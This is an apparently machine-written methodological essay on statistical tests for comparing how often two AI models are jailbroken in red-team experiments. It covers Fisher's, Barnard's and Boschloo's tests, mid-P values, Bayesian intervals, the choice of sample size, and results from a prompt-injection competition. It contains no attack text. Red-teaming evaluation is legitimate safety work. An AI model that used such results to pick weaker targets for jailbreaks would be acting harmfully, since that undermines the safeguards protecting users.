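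The competition's rates are only a rough guide to what another red team would find. Participants chose which models to attack, though without knowing their names, and a few skilled attackers had a disproportionate influence on the results. The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues divided 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts to get 3.2% overall. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and dividing by that number would give 12.8%.

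Stronger attacks can make a small experiment much more informative. Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model and tried them on all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. At these rates, Fisher's test comparing those two models would have 59% power with ten attempts per model and 97% with twenty. But the selection exaggerates the gap, because most of the attacks came from successes against the less robust models and only 44 from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. A red team that reuses known attacks should choose them without favouring either model.

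### A non-significant result is not evidence of equal safety

With ten attempts per model, a non-significant result is very weak evidence that two models are equally easy to jailbreak, because it is common even when one is five times as easy as the other. If both models have a true success rate of 30%, 98.8% of comparisons are non-significant. If the rates are 50% and 10%, 70.5% still are. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

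At the competition's rates, a non-significant result gives the red team almost no information. With twenty attempts per model, two models with rates of 8.5% and 0.5% would produce one 98% of the time, and two identical models would produce one almost every time. Even if both models resist all twenty attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model's success rate extends from zero to 17%, twice the highest rate in the competition.

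In the running example, the red team should therefore not report that models A and B are equally safe. The melded interval for the difference in their success rates includes both zero and differences large enough to determine which model to release.

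## Less conservative tests for fixed attempts

Unconditional tests include all 121 tables that ten attempts per model can produce, not only the five with four successes in total. This can make them less conservative than Fisher's test, but the models' shared success probability *r* no longer cancels, so these tests need another way to handle it.

### Barnard's test

The British statistician George Barnard published the first unconditional test in 1945, although he later retracted it. The red team begins by ranking all the tables by how strongly they suggest a difference. One common ranking uses the pooled z-statistic, which is the difference between the success rates divided by the standard error it would have if both models shared one rate. With *a* successes in ten attempts on model A, *b* in ten on model B, and *p* = (*a* + *b*)/20, the statistic is

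z = (*a*/10 − *b*/10) / √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × 2/10)

For four successes against none, z is 2.24. Five against one is also a gap of forty percentage points, but its z is only 1.95, so it ranks lower. Of the 121 tables, 46 have a z of at least 2.24 in either direction, including 5–0, 6–1 and 7–2.

The red team then calculates the probability of getting one of these 46 tables when the models are equally vulnerable. That probability depends on *r*, so the team tries every value from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest result. The probability is 0.9% when *r* is 10%, 3.0% at 20% and 3.7% at 30%, and it peaks at 4.2% when *r* is 50%. Barnard's p-value is therefore 0.042, and the difference is significant at the 5% level.

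Taking the worst case guarantees the false-positive rate whatever the true *r* is. In the running example, the worst case is a success rate of 50%, although only four of the twenty attempts succeeded. Berger and Boos proposed taking the worst case only over a very wide confidence interval for *r*, and adding the small chance that the interval misses *r* to the p-value. Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, gives a table for which a 99.99% interval lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499, so the worst case for that table must have been at a success rate that the data practically ruled out. In the running example, the 99.99% interval still includes 50%, so the refinement doesn't help.

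Tables can also be ranked by an unpooled z-statistic, which estimates each model's variability separately. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, notes that the pooled and unpooled versions rank the tables identically when the groups are the same size. With unequal groups they can differ, and Fay and Hunsberger recommend the pooled version because it can be much more powerful. Barnard's own ranking starts with the most lopsided tables and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring table gives the lowest worst-case false-positive rate. In a comparison cited by Fay and Hunsberger, this ranking was the most powerful on average, but it is slow to compute.

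### Boschloo's test

In 1970 Boschloo proposed using Fisher's p-value only to rank the tables, then taking the worst case over *r* as before. In the running example, Fisher's p-value is 0.087, and the tables with a Fisher p-value of 0.087 or less are the same 46 as before, so Boschloo's p-value is also 0.042.

Boschloo's test never has less power than Fisher's, and the proof is short. Take any table and call its Fisher p-value *f*. Boschloo's p-value is the highest probability, over all values of *r*, of getting a table with a Fisher p-value of *f* or less:

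Boschloo's p-value = max over *r* of P(Fisher's p-value ≤ *f*) ≤ *f*

The inequality holds because Fisher's p-value is valid, so its chance of being *f* or less is at most *f*. Boschloo's p-value is therefore never larger than Fisher's. Every table that is significant under Fisher's test is also significant under Boschloo's, and any additional significant tables raise its power.

With ten attempts per model, Boschloo's test adds 12 tables to the 34 that are significant under Fisher's. If model B has been jailbroken four times or fewer, one fewer success against model A than under Fisher's test is enough: four to none, six to one, seven to two, eight to three or nine to four. Fisher's test would give the same results with a threshold of 10%, or any other from 8.7% up to just under 14.1%. Even so, the actual false-positive rate never exceeds 4.2%.

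The next table gives the power when model B's true success rate is 10%.

| Model A's true success rate | Power of Boschloo's test, 10 attempts each | Gain over Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 9 points |
| 40% | 29% | 14 points |
| 50% | 47% | 18 points |
| 60% | 66% | 19 points |
| 70% | 82% | 16 points |
| 80% | 94% | 10 points |

If the true rates are 40% and zero, the power rises from 37% to 62%, because four successes are now enough for a significant result. The test still misses many large differences. When the true rates are 50% and 10%, it misses the difference more than half the time.

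### The mid-P value

The mid-P value keeps Fisher's restriction to tables with the observed total but counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the running example, no split of four successes is more lopsided than four against none, so the two-sided mid-P value is half of 0.087, or 0.043. For six successes against one, the more lopsided splits have a combined probability of 0.3%, and the 6–1 and 1–6 splits together have 5.4%. The mid-P value is 0.3% plus half of 5.4%, or 0.030, compared with 0.057 under Fisher's test.

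One reason to count only half the observed table's probability is to match the average of an ideal p-value. When the null hypothesis holds, an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Fisher's p-value averages more because it includes the table's whole probability. Lydersen notes that the mid-P value, which includes half, averages 0.5.

The mid-P test doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate at or below 5%. With ten attempts per model, the same 46 tables are significant under the mid-P test and Boschloo's test, so the rate stays below 5%. With eleven attempts per model, the rate reaches 5.3% if both models have a true jailbreak rate of 50%. Such excesses are usually small. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of group sizes and success rates, in which the mid-P test's false-positive rate typically stayed at or below 5% in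 90% to 95% of cases.

In *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller*, Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007) reanalyse a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest to compare the tests. One of 34 children on a high dose was alive after 24 hours, against seven of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, the mid-P value is 0.030 and an unconditional test gives 0.028. The unconditional test is calculated from 1,225 possible tables, while Fisher's uses only nine. Lydersen and colleagues advise researchers to "practically never use Fisher's exact test".

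### A Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that model A is more vulnerable than model B, which none of these p-values does. It requires a prior for each model, a distribution describing what the red team believes about the success rate before making any attempts. Howard argues that it is often more natural to ask which of two populations has the higher rate, because nobody believes that two different populations have exactly the same rate. The same is true of two different AI models.

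A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, written Beta(1, 1). The red team updates it by adding the number of successes to the first parameter and the number of failures to the second. Four successes and six failures give Beta(5, 7) for model A, and ten failures give Beta(1, 11) for model B. The probability that B's rate is higher than A's is then exactly 1/57, or about 1.8%, so the probability that A is more vulnerable is about 98.2%.

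This figure doesn't depend much on the assumption that all rates are equally likely. If the red team expected low rates and gave both models a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 10%, the probability would be 97.7%.

Treating the two models as unrelated is a more serious assumption. If model A resists an attack, model B is probably more likely than average to resist it too, especially if their training was similar. Howard recommends priors that link the two rates and finds that even fairly mild links make conclusions from small samples much more cautious. Howard's proposed standard prior is more conservative than Fisher's test in small samples and less conservative in larger ones. A red team that reports 98.2% should therefore say that it assumed independent uniform priors.

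### Fisher's p-value as a Bayesian probability

In 1969 the statistician Altham related such probabilities to Fisher's test. Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the probability that model B is more vulnerable when the priors are Beta(0, 1) for model A and Beta(1, 0) for model B. The parameters act like earlier attempts, so these priors add one failed attack to model A's record and one successful attack to model B's. They therefore bias the result against finding that A is more vulnerable.

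The running example confirms this. After the twenty attempts, the distributions are Beta(4, 7) for A and Beta(1, 10) for B. If A's success rate is *x*, the probability that B's is higher is (1 − *x*)¹⁰. Averaging this over the distribution for A gives

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 5,040/116,280 = 0.043

which is Fisher's one-sided p-value. Both priors are "improper", meaning that they are not true probability distributions until the data arrive. The prior for A piles up near a rate of zero and the prior for B near 100%.

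The relationship also simplifies the analysis with uniform priors. The red team adds one success to model A's results and one failure to model B's, then runs Fisher's one-sided test. When the adjusted results are five successes in eleven attempts for A and none in eleven for B, the p-value is 462/26,334, the 1.8% found above.

With ten attempts per model, a red team could declare a difference whenever uniform priors give a probability of at least 97.5% that one particular model is more vulnerable. This rule declares a difference for the same 46 tables as Boschloo's test and the mid-P value, so the choice between these methods affects how the red team describes its result but not whether it declares a difference.

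### Simulated comparisons of language models

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several of these methods on simulated evaluations of language models. For comparisons of two models on separate sets of questions, they used 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per model. For each number of questions, they drew 100 pairs of true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets from each pair. They then checked how often each method's interval contained the true difference or the true odds ratio.

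With few questions, textbook intervals for the difference, which use a normal approximation, contained the true value far less often than they should. Intervals from Fisher's test contained the true odds ratio more often than their stated confidence level, especially in small samples. With ten questions per model, 17% of the Fisher intervals were infinitely wide, as Fisher's interval is in the running example. The share was 43.5% with three questions and 1.9% with 100.

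Bayesian intervals with uniform priors had close to their stated coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them for small comparisons. In the running example, the 95% Bayesian interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 2.5 to 64 percentage points, compared with −4 to 74 for the melded interval.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions and with fixed rates. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones and often did better, especially in small samples. But the most extreme fixed rate tested was 95%, and a red team may be comparing models that are jailbroken in 1% of attempts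 or fewer.

### The limit of what an exact test can do

Any rule for declaring a difference is a list of the tables that count as significant, and with ten attempts per model there are 2¹²¹ possible lists. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026), in *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, use optimisation software to find the best list for a one-sided test. They treat this as a knapsack problem, where a table's value is how much it adds to the average power and its weight is how much it adds to the false-positive rate. The software maximises the total value while keeping the false-positive rate within the threshold for every success rate the two models could share. The list must also include every table more lopsided than one already on it.

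At a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, the gains in power over Fisher's test are large in small samples. With ten observations per group and true rates of 1% and 51%, power is 80%, compared with 60% for Fisher's test. With groups of four and sixteen and true rates of 1% and 71%, it is 82%, compared with 47%. Baas and colleagues recommend moving away from Fisher's test in small samples, except when the analysis relies on the random assignment itself.

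The gains over other unconditional tests are much smaller. With ten observations per group, there is no gain because the optimal list contains the same tables as Boschloo's test. With larger groups, the best test depends on the true rates. For 25 per group and rates of 1% and 27%, the optimal test has 80% power, while an unconditional test that ranks tables by the pooled z-statistic has 84%. The optimal test has higher power on average over all pairs of rates, but not at every pair.

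Fay and Hunsberger advise against pursuing maximum power. It takes more computation, and it can produce contradictions such as a 99% confidence interval that does not contain the 95% interval. Their recommendations depend on what the researcher needs:

- For speed, they suggest Fisher's one-sided test with melded intervals.
- For more power with a guaranteed false-positive rate, they suggest a one-sided unconditional test. One good option ranks the tables by their one-sided mid-P values but calculates the p-value by taking the worst case over *r*.
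- If the guarantee isn't essential, the mid-P version of Fisher's test is a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests.

Boschloo's test is a sensible default for most red-team comparisons with a fixed number of attempts. Like Fisher's test, it guarantees that the false positive rate won't exceed the chosen significance level, and it never has less power than Fisher's test. It is available in SciPy and in R's Exact and exact2x2 packages. The mid-P value is a reasonable substitute when the red team must calculate by hand.

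### Planning the number of attempts

To plan a comparison, the red team chooses the smallest difference it wants to detect and guesses the two true success rates. It then increases the number of attempts until the test reaches the target power at those rates.

For true rates of 3% and 20%, Lydersen and colleagues find that Fisher's test needs 60 observations per group to reach 80% power, while Boschloo's test and the mid-P test need 52. A red team that switched from Fisher's test to either of these would need 104 attempts in total instead of 120.

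The saving is similar at lower rates. Distinguishing the prompt-injection competition's highest and lowest rates, 8.5% and 0.5%, with 80% power takes about 95 attempts per model with the mid-P test and about 110 with Fisher's. With twenty attempts per model, the mid-P test has only 2% power, about the same as Fisher's, because too few attacks succeed. If one model resists every attack, the mid-P test needs four successes on the other for a significant result with four to fifteen attempts per model, and five with any larger number.

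Like Fisher's test, unconditional tests can lose power when only one group grows. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, with true rates of 40% and 90% and nine observations in the first group, enlarging the second group from seven to eight lowers the power from 61.9% to 53.7%. A red team should calculate the power for several nearby numbers of attempts before choosing one.

### Choosing the test before seeing the results

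The red team should choose its test before it makes any attempts, because different tests can disagree about the same table. They happen to agree closely in the running example, except for Fisher's. One more failed attempt on each model is enough to separate them:

| Test | p-value for 4/10 against 0/10 | p-value for 4/11 against 0/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| Barnard's, pooled z | 0.042 | 0.036 |
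| Boschloo's | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| Mid-P | 0.043 | 0.045 |

The two extra failures lower Barnard's p-value and raise Boschloo's above 5%. With eleven attempts per model, the z-statistic ranks four jailbreaks against none as more extreme than seven against two or eight against three, so Barnard's test no longer counts those two tables toward its p-value. Boschloo's test still does. Neither result is wrong, but a red team that sees both could report whichever it prefers.

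Fisher's test can still be too conservative with larger samples. Baas and colleagues reanalyse a Merck trial in which 131 of 132 participants in one group and 140 of 148 in the other were free of a certain rash. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0271, which is not significant at the trial's one-sided threshold of 0.025. Three unconditional tests give p-values between 0.0130 and 0.0144, which are significant.

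A red team that gets a p-value of 0.087 from Fisher's test and then switches to Boschloo's still has a false-positive rate below 5%, because every result that is significant under Fisher's test is also significant under Boschloo's. But if it runs a one-sided Boschloo's test and picks the direction after seeing which model was jailbroken more often, its false-positive rate can reach about 9% with ten attempts per model. Readers of the final report can't tell which of these happened unless the red team recorded its plan in advance. The plan should state the test, the ranking it uses, the threshold, the number of attempts, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.

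## The dispute over treating the total of successes as fixed

Unconditional tests are now easy to run, but Fisher's test is still a standard choice. Baas and colleagues searched a registry of clinical trials in July 2026 and found that 25% to 30% of the analyses comparing two groups on a binary or categorical outcome used it. Habit may explain some of this, but many statisticians also believe that a test should use only tables with the observed total of successes, even when the design did not fix that total. If they are right, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests gain their extra power by counting results that are irrelevant to the one the red team got.

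### Barnard's example

When Barnard proposed his test in 1945, he argued from an example with six observations. In red-team terms, all three attempts on model A succeed and all three on model B fail. If both models have the same success probability *r*, the probability of this table is *r*³ × (1 − *r*)³, which reaches its maximum of 1/64, or 1.6%, when *r* is 50%. Fisher's test is restricted to tables with three successes in total. There are 20 ways to place three successes among six attempts, so its one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

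Yates accepted both figures and showed how they are related. If *r* is 50%, six attempts produce exactly three successes with probability 20/64, or 31%. Multiplying this by Fisher's p-value gives Barnard's:

20/64 × 1/20 = 1/64

The two sides therefore disagree only about whether the chance of getting three successes in total belongs in the p-value.

Yates thought that the total of three successes should not count as evidence of a difference between the models. Three is the most likely total from six attempts when both models have a jailbreak rate *r* of 50%, and getting it is no reason to think that model A is weaker than model B. Barnard's figure of 1 in 64 is lower than Fisher's 1 in 20 only because it includes the chance of getting that total. The argument for including this chance is that the six attempts could have produced a different total. If a red team declares a difference only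 after three successes against model A and none against model B, it will be wrong in at most one of every 64 comparisons between equal models. Reporting the risk as 1 in 20 makes it sound more than three times as high as it is.

Barnard changed his mind within a few years. Yates quotes Fisher's 1956 remark that Barnard had "frankly avowed" in 1949 that he now agreed with Fisher and Yates. In 1982 the statistician Graham Upton reviewed 22 tests for these tables and concluded that Fisher's test was very conservative and inappropriate. According to Howard, Barnard later persuaded Upton to change his mind too.

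### The total as an ancillary statistic

The main idea behind Fisher's opposition to Barnard's test is fairly simple, although Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003) call his reasons "esoteric" in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*. Fisher held that we should treat an ancillary statistic as fixed at its observed value. An ancillary statistic is a feature of the data that contains no information about the quantity of interest, although it may show how precisely we can estimate that quantity.

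Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a grant application for a trial with 100 patients per treatment. The funder will probably reject it, in which case the trial will have no patients. If the funder approves it, the researchers will analyse their data as a trial with 100 patients per treatment. Nobody would adjust the p-value for the chance that the grant might have been rejected.

Fisher's supporters see the total number of successes in the same way. Choi and colleagues consider a case with the same totals as the running example, ten observations per group and four successes in total. With these totals, the table's odds ratio must be 0, 7/27, 1, 27/7 or infinity. Each value that points to one group has a counterpart that points equally strongly to the other, so the total gives no hint of which model is weaker.

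The total does show how informative the experiment was. If none or all of the twenty attempts succeed, the red team can learn nothing about the difference between the models. If ten succeed, the successes could be split anywhere from five for each model to all ten for one. Yates concluded that the total measures the experiment's sensitivity and that a test should treat it as fixed "whatever the origin of the table".

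### A bet on ten cards

Yates supported this with a bet. A dealer shuffles two packs of cards and deals five cards face down from each. The players bet on whether the cards from pack A include at least three more reds than those from pack B. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, this happens 5.5% of the time, so the fair odds are about 17 to 1.

Now suppose the dealer shuffles the ten cards together and turns them face up. The players can count the red cards but can't tell which pack each came from. With five red cards, the chance that pack A supplied at least three more than pack B is 10.3%. With three or seven it is 8.3%, with four or six it is 2.4%, and with any other number it is zero. A player who bets at 17 to 1 only when there are three, five or seven red cards gains an average of 68% of the stake per bet, so an opponent who keeps offering those odds whatever the count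 will lose a lot of money.

A red team always knows its total by the time it calculates a p-value, so it is in the position of the player who has seen the cards. In the running example, the p-value of 0.042 from Barnard's and Boschloo's tests is an average over all the totals that twenty attempts can produce when *r* is 50%:

| Total successes | Probability of this total | Probability of a table at least as lopsided, given this total |
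|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 2.3% |

The figures for more than ten successes mirror those for fewer than ten. When *r* is 50%, twenty attempts rarely produce only four successes, so tables with four successes account for less than 1% of the 0.042. The rest comes from experiments with totals other than the four successes the red team got. Among experiments with four successes, all four are against the same model 8.7% of the time, which is Fisher's p-value.

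The bet shows that knowing the total helps predict how often equal models will produce a lopsided split, but this doesn't settle the dispute. A red team that wants to know how often its rule will mislead it over a year of comparisons doesn't need that prediction, because those comparisons will have many different totals.

### How much information the total contains

Critics of Fisher's test object that the total of successes is not exactly ancillary, and Yates conceded that it can contain a little information about whether the rates differ. If every attack on model A succeeds and every attack on model B fails, ten attempts on each always give a total of ten successes. Two models that are each jailbroken half the time give that total only 17.6% of the time. A total of ten is therefore some evidence of a difference, although it doesn't show which model is weaker. The evidence is much weaker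 for less extreme rates. If the true rates are 80% and 20%, the probability of a total of ten is 22.4%, only 1.3 times as high as for the equal models.

Barnard made a similar calculation in the discussion published with Yates's paper, using his earlier example of three successes against none. He compared two models with equal success rates to a pair whose odds ratio is about 7.4. The probability of three successes in total is 36% for the unequal pair and 31% for the equal one, so the total hardly helps to tell the pairs apart. Given that total, the probability that all three successes fall on model A is 42% for the unequal pair and 5% for the equal one. Barnard measured information by the logarithm of the ratio between the two pairs' probabilities, and found almost 14 times as much in how the successes were split between the models as in their total.

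Choi and colleagues plotted how well different odds ratios predict the observed total, for groups of various sizes. The plots were symmetrical and nearly flat for groups of equal size, so the total gave no indication of which group had the higher success rate. When the sizes differed, the total could point slightly towards one group, and in the most extreme example this was the wrong group, judging by the full table. Choi and colleagues conclude that conditioning on the total loses virtually no information. They add that the statistician Roderick Little had called the total an "approximate ancillary statistic" in 1989, and that the epidemiologist Sander Greenland defended Fisher's test on different grounds in 1991.

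Howard is less sure that the loss is negligible. In one example, 3 of 18 observations in the first group are successes, and 7 of 12 in the second. A Bayesian with uniform priors starts with a 50% probability that the second group has the higher success rate. Learning only the size of each group and the total of ten successes raises this to 59%. Observing just one success in the second group instead would have raised it to 67%.

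This shift happens because the groups differ in size. With groups of equal size and the same prior for each, the probability stays at 50% whatever the total is. A red team can therefore avoid Howard's objection by making the same number of attempts on each model.

Tests that treat the total of successes as fixed and tests that don't differ much more in their p-values than in the strength of the evidence they use. In the running example, the p-value is 0.087 with the total fixed and 0.042 without. The observed table is 27 times as probable if the true rates are 40% and zero, which fit the data best, as it is if both are 20%, the best fit without a difference. If we consider only tables with four successes, the ratio is 23. Both ratios exaggerate the evidence for a difference because we chose the rates after seeing the results.

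Choi and colleagues explain why. These two figures are likelihood ratios, which depend only on the result that occurred. A p-value also depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and conditioning removes most of those. They therefore prefer to report likelihood ratios, and suggest deriving p-values from them when a journal requires one.

### The case for judging a test by its error rates

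The other side follows the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated a test as a rule for making decisions. On this view, a good rule rarely errs in repeated use, and the repetitions should follow the experiment's actual design. If the red team repeats its comparison next month, it will again make ten attempts per model, but it probably won't get four successes in total.

Joseph Berkson applied this standard to Fisher's test in a 1978 paper, *In Dispraise of the Exact Test*, which Yates discusses at length. With ten observations per group and a one-sided threshold of 5%, Berkson found that the actual false-positive rate of Fisher's test was 2.1% when *r* was 50% and 1.5% when *r* was 20%. The rates for an ordinary chi-squared test were 5.8% and 4.6%. Berkson also imagined a trial in which a new treatment cures 30 of 35 patients and the current one cures 24 of 35. The chi-squared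 test gives a p-value of 0.044 and Fisher's gives 0.077. Berkson suggested that a scientist who missed a better treatment this way might call Fisher's test "destructive" rather than conservative.

Yates replied that a p-value of 0.077, or 1 in 13, is still worthwhile evidence for the new treatment, and that no scientist would decide the matter on one trial of this size. He blamed the fixed threshold rather than the test. If we toss a fair coin ten times, the probability of at least eight heads is 5.5% and of at least nine is 1.1%. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore has a false-positive rate of 1.1%, even though it conditions only on the number of tosses. Yates recommended reporting the p-value itself, which avoids the problem.

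This reply doesn't help a red team that has to act on its results. If the team uses Fisher's test, it will miss real differences that Boschloo's test would detect, which is why Lydersen and colleagues advised against Fisher's test.

Fisher's test loses power, but its false-positive rate is at most 5% for every total of successes. By contrast, the rate for Boschloo's test is 8.7% among comparisons with exactly four successes. Baas and colleagues note that regulators have reason to prefer a test that limits the rate for every total.

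Conditioning on the total number of successes, as Fisher's test does, doesn't always reduce power. *Exact statistical analysis for RA clinical trials* (2024) examines trials that use the results so far to decide which treatment the next participants receive. In some of these designs, a conditional test has more power than an unconditional one.

Yates also suggested how people who must make decisions could handle results that can't be significant. Pearson had described a quality check for armour-piercing shot, in which testers fired twelve from a new batch and twelve standard ones at a steel plate and rejected the batch if it did significantly worse. Yates pointed out that if nearly all of the shot penetrate the plate, or nearly none do, the result can't be significant even if the batch is defective. He proposed calling such results "no verdict" and testing the batch again.

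In a version with five shots of each kind, Yates calculated that this would happen 11% of the time if every shot had a 50% chance of penetrating, and 30% of the time if the chance was one in three. Among the other tests, the false-positive rate was about 6% in both cases. A red team using Fisher's test could adopt the same label. With ten attempts per model and a 5% threshold, it would report four successes against none as "no verdict", which is less misleading than "no significant difference".

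### Routledge's reply

Calculations of error rates depend on the binomial model, which assumes that attempts are independent and that every attempt on a given AI model has the same probability of success. Routledge (1992), in *Resolving the conflict over Fisher's exact test*, argues that these assumptions are often unrealistic, even in planned experiments, and that violating them makes Fisher's test less conservative than critics calculate. This argument is relevant to red teaming because some prompts are much more effective than others and attackers learn from earlier attempts.

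However, the binomial model's unrealistic assumptions are not a reliable defence of Fisher's test. Departures from the model can also make the test more conservative. Suppose a red team uses the same ten prompts on both models, and two of them always work while the other eight never do. Each model then has two successes every time, and no test will raise a false alarm. Other departures create extra false alarms, but nothing ensures that the false alarm rate will stay within 5%.

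Routledge also attributes the remaining conservatism to discreteness, rather than to any extra information that unconditional tests use, and finds that the mid-P value removes most of that conservatism. A red team that doesn't need a guaranteed false-positive rate can therefore accept Yates's argument for conditioning and still avoid most of the loss of power.

### Reporting evidence or making a decision

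Martín Andrés and colleagues observe that researchers still choose between these tests according to which side they favour. The two sides accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about which probability the reader needs. For the example with 3 successes in 18 and 7 in 12, Howard writes out the statement each side would make, and both are true. If the first group's true rate were at least as high as the second's, a result this extreme would occur in at most 1.23% of all repetitions, and in at most 2.42% of repetitions with ten successes in total.

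One answer depends on whether the experiment will actually be repeated. Howard quotes the statistician Erich Lehmann, who thought conditioning more appropriate when repetitions are "potential rather than actual", because the interest is then in the particular result. Barnard came to a similar view. According to Yates, Barnard discussed the properties of test procedures separately, but firmly recommended that individual experimenters use only Fisher's test when reporting their results.

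A red team that publishes a single comparison of models A and B is like Barnard's individual experimenter. Its readers want to know how strong the evidence from these twenty attempts is. The team can report the counts and either Fisher's p-value or the mid-P value, without declaring the result significant or not.

A developer may instead compare every new version of a model with the previous one, make ten attempts on each, and delay the release if the new version is significantly easier to jailbreak. Because this developer actually repeats the comparison, it needs to know how often the rule will delay a release unnecessarily and how often it will let through a version that is easier to jailbreak. Fay and Hunsberger conclude that no method has every desirable property, so the choice depends on which properties matter most. Overall error rates matter most to this developer, which is a reason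 to prefer Boschloo's test. The test's higher false-positive rate at some totals matters little, because the developer bears the consequences of all the comparisons together.

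## Red-team designs that fix both totals

The dispute over conditioning no longer matters when the design fixes the total number of successes, because tables with any other total cannot occur. According to Choi and colleagues, the statisticians Egon Pearson and Oscar Kempthorne thought Fisher's test appropriate only for data from such designs. A red team can fix both totals in at least four ways, but two of them provide little information about jailbreak rates.

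### Counting the most harmful half as successes

A red team can fix the number of successes in advance, as in the earlier example of a judge who picks the four most harmful of twenty responses without seeing the models' names. The judge could also rank all twenty by harmfulness, with the top ten counting as successes. If both models respond to attacks in the same way, each of the C(20, 10) = 184,756 sets of ten responses is equally likely to be the top ten, so the number of successes from model A follows the hypergeometric distribution.

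Statisticians call this a median test because it splits the responses at their median. SciPy's function for it returns a table of the counts above and below the median, which the user can pass to Fisher's test.

The median test assumes more than equal medians. In a mailing-list reply, *help comparing two median with R*, Dalgaard (2007) doubted that it is an exact test for medians when two groups have the same median but very different spreads. A simple example supports the doubt. Suppose all of model B's responses are moderately harmful, while each of model A's is equally likely to be much worse or completely harmless. B's responses then fill the middle of the ranking, and the number of A's ten responses in the top half behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. A split of 8–2 or wider occurs 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% under the hypergeometric distribution. The null hypothesis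 is therefore that the two models' responses have the same distribution of harmfulness, not only the same median.

A quota also can't show that both models are safe or that both are unsafe. Suppose every attack succeeds on both models, but model A's answers are always more detailed. All ten successes under the quota then belong to A, and the two-sided p-value is about 1 in 92,000, even though the two jailbreak rates are equal. The same would happen if both models refused every request and A's refusals were slightly less firm.

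If the judge has ranked all the responses, splitting them into a top and bottom half also loses information. Frank (2010), in *median test*, tells a researcher with mouse data that the median test usually amounts to discarding about a third of the animals, and prefers the Wilcoxon test, which adds up the ranks in each group. Suppose there are four responses per model and model A's are the first, second, third and fifth most harmful. Fisher's test uses only the fact that A has three of the top four, which gives a one-sided p-value of 17/70, or 24%. The Wilcoxon test gives 2/70, or 2.9%, because only one of the 70 possible rankings puts A's responses higher overall than the observed one.

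### Asking a judge which model wrote each transcript

The design closest to the tea experiment asks a judge to identify which model produced each transcript. The red team takes ten transcripts from each model, removes the model names, shuffles the transcripts, and tells the judge there are ten of each. The judge must attribute exactly ten to model A and ten to model B, so all four row and column totals are ten.

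If the judge can't tell the models apart, the ten transcripts attributed to A are a random draw from the twenty, so the number that actually came from A has a hypergeometric distribution. To reach the 5% level, the judge must correctly identify at least eight of the ten transcripts from each model.

Detecting a weak ability takes many more transcripts. *Contingency Tables* gives the example of a tea taster who correctly identifies 29 of 48 cups of each kind. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.041. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.066 and a one-sided p-value of 0.033 in the direction of a genuine ability.

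However, a significant result shows only that the judge can tell the models apart, which may be because one of them uses more bullet points. A judge could easily get a perfect score on two models with identical jailbreak rates. The design can also miss a real difference. Suppose four of A's transcripts contain jailbreaks, as in the running example, and the other sixteen transcripts are indistinguishable refusals. A judge who attributes the four jailbreaks to A must guess which six of the rest are A's, and has only a 9% chance of correctly identifying at least eight of A's ten transcripts.

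The design is more useful as a check on blinding. If the judge who marks successes can recognise the models by their style, a prejudice against one of them could affect the marks. The red team could run this test on a few transcripts and remove stylistic clues before marking starts.

### Dividing a fixed set of attacks at random

The third design comes closer to answering the red team's question. The team collects twenty attacks, and a computer randomly assigns ten to model A and the other ten to model B.

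Yates explains why this can fix both totals, using the example of a trial of a new serum. If nobody received the serum, some number of the participants, unknown to the experimenter, would be "fated to contract the disease". If the serum has no effect, giving it to half of them doesn't change that number. In the same way, if it makes no difference which model receives an attack, each attack was bound to succeed or fail before the computer divided them. In the running example, four of the twenty were bound to succeed, and the division determined only which model they were used on. Of the 184,756 possible divisions, 8,008 assign all four to model A, so the probability of this is 0.043, the one-sided p-value found earlier.

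Chance enters the calculation only through the random division of the twenty attacks, not through a binomial model. Some attacks can therefore be much stronger than others, and the twenty don't have to be a random sample of all possible attacks. Yates notes that participants in a comparative trial may be chosen simply because they suit the experiment, and a red team's attacks are usually hand-picked in this way. However, the conclusion applies only to these twenty attacks, and extending it to others requires an argument that the twenty are typical.

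Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, turn this reasoning into a proof. Each attack has two potential outcomes, one for each model, and the red team observes only one of them. Under the null hypothesis, the two outcomes are the same for every attack, so the team also knows the outcomes it didn't observe and can work out what any other division of the attacks between the models would have produced.

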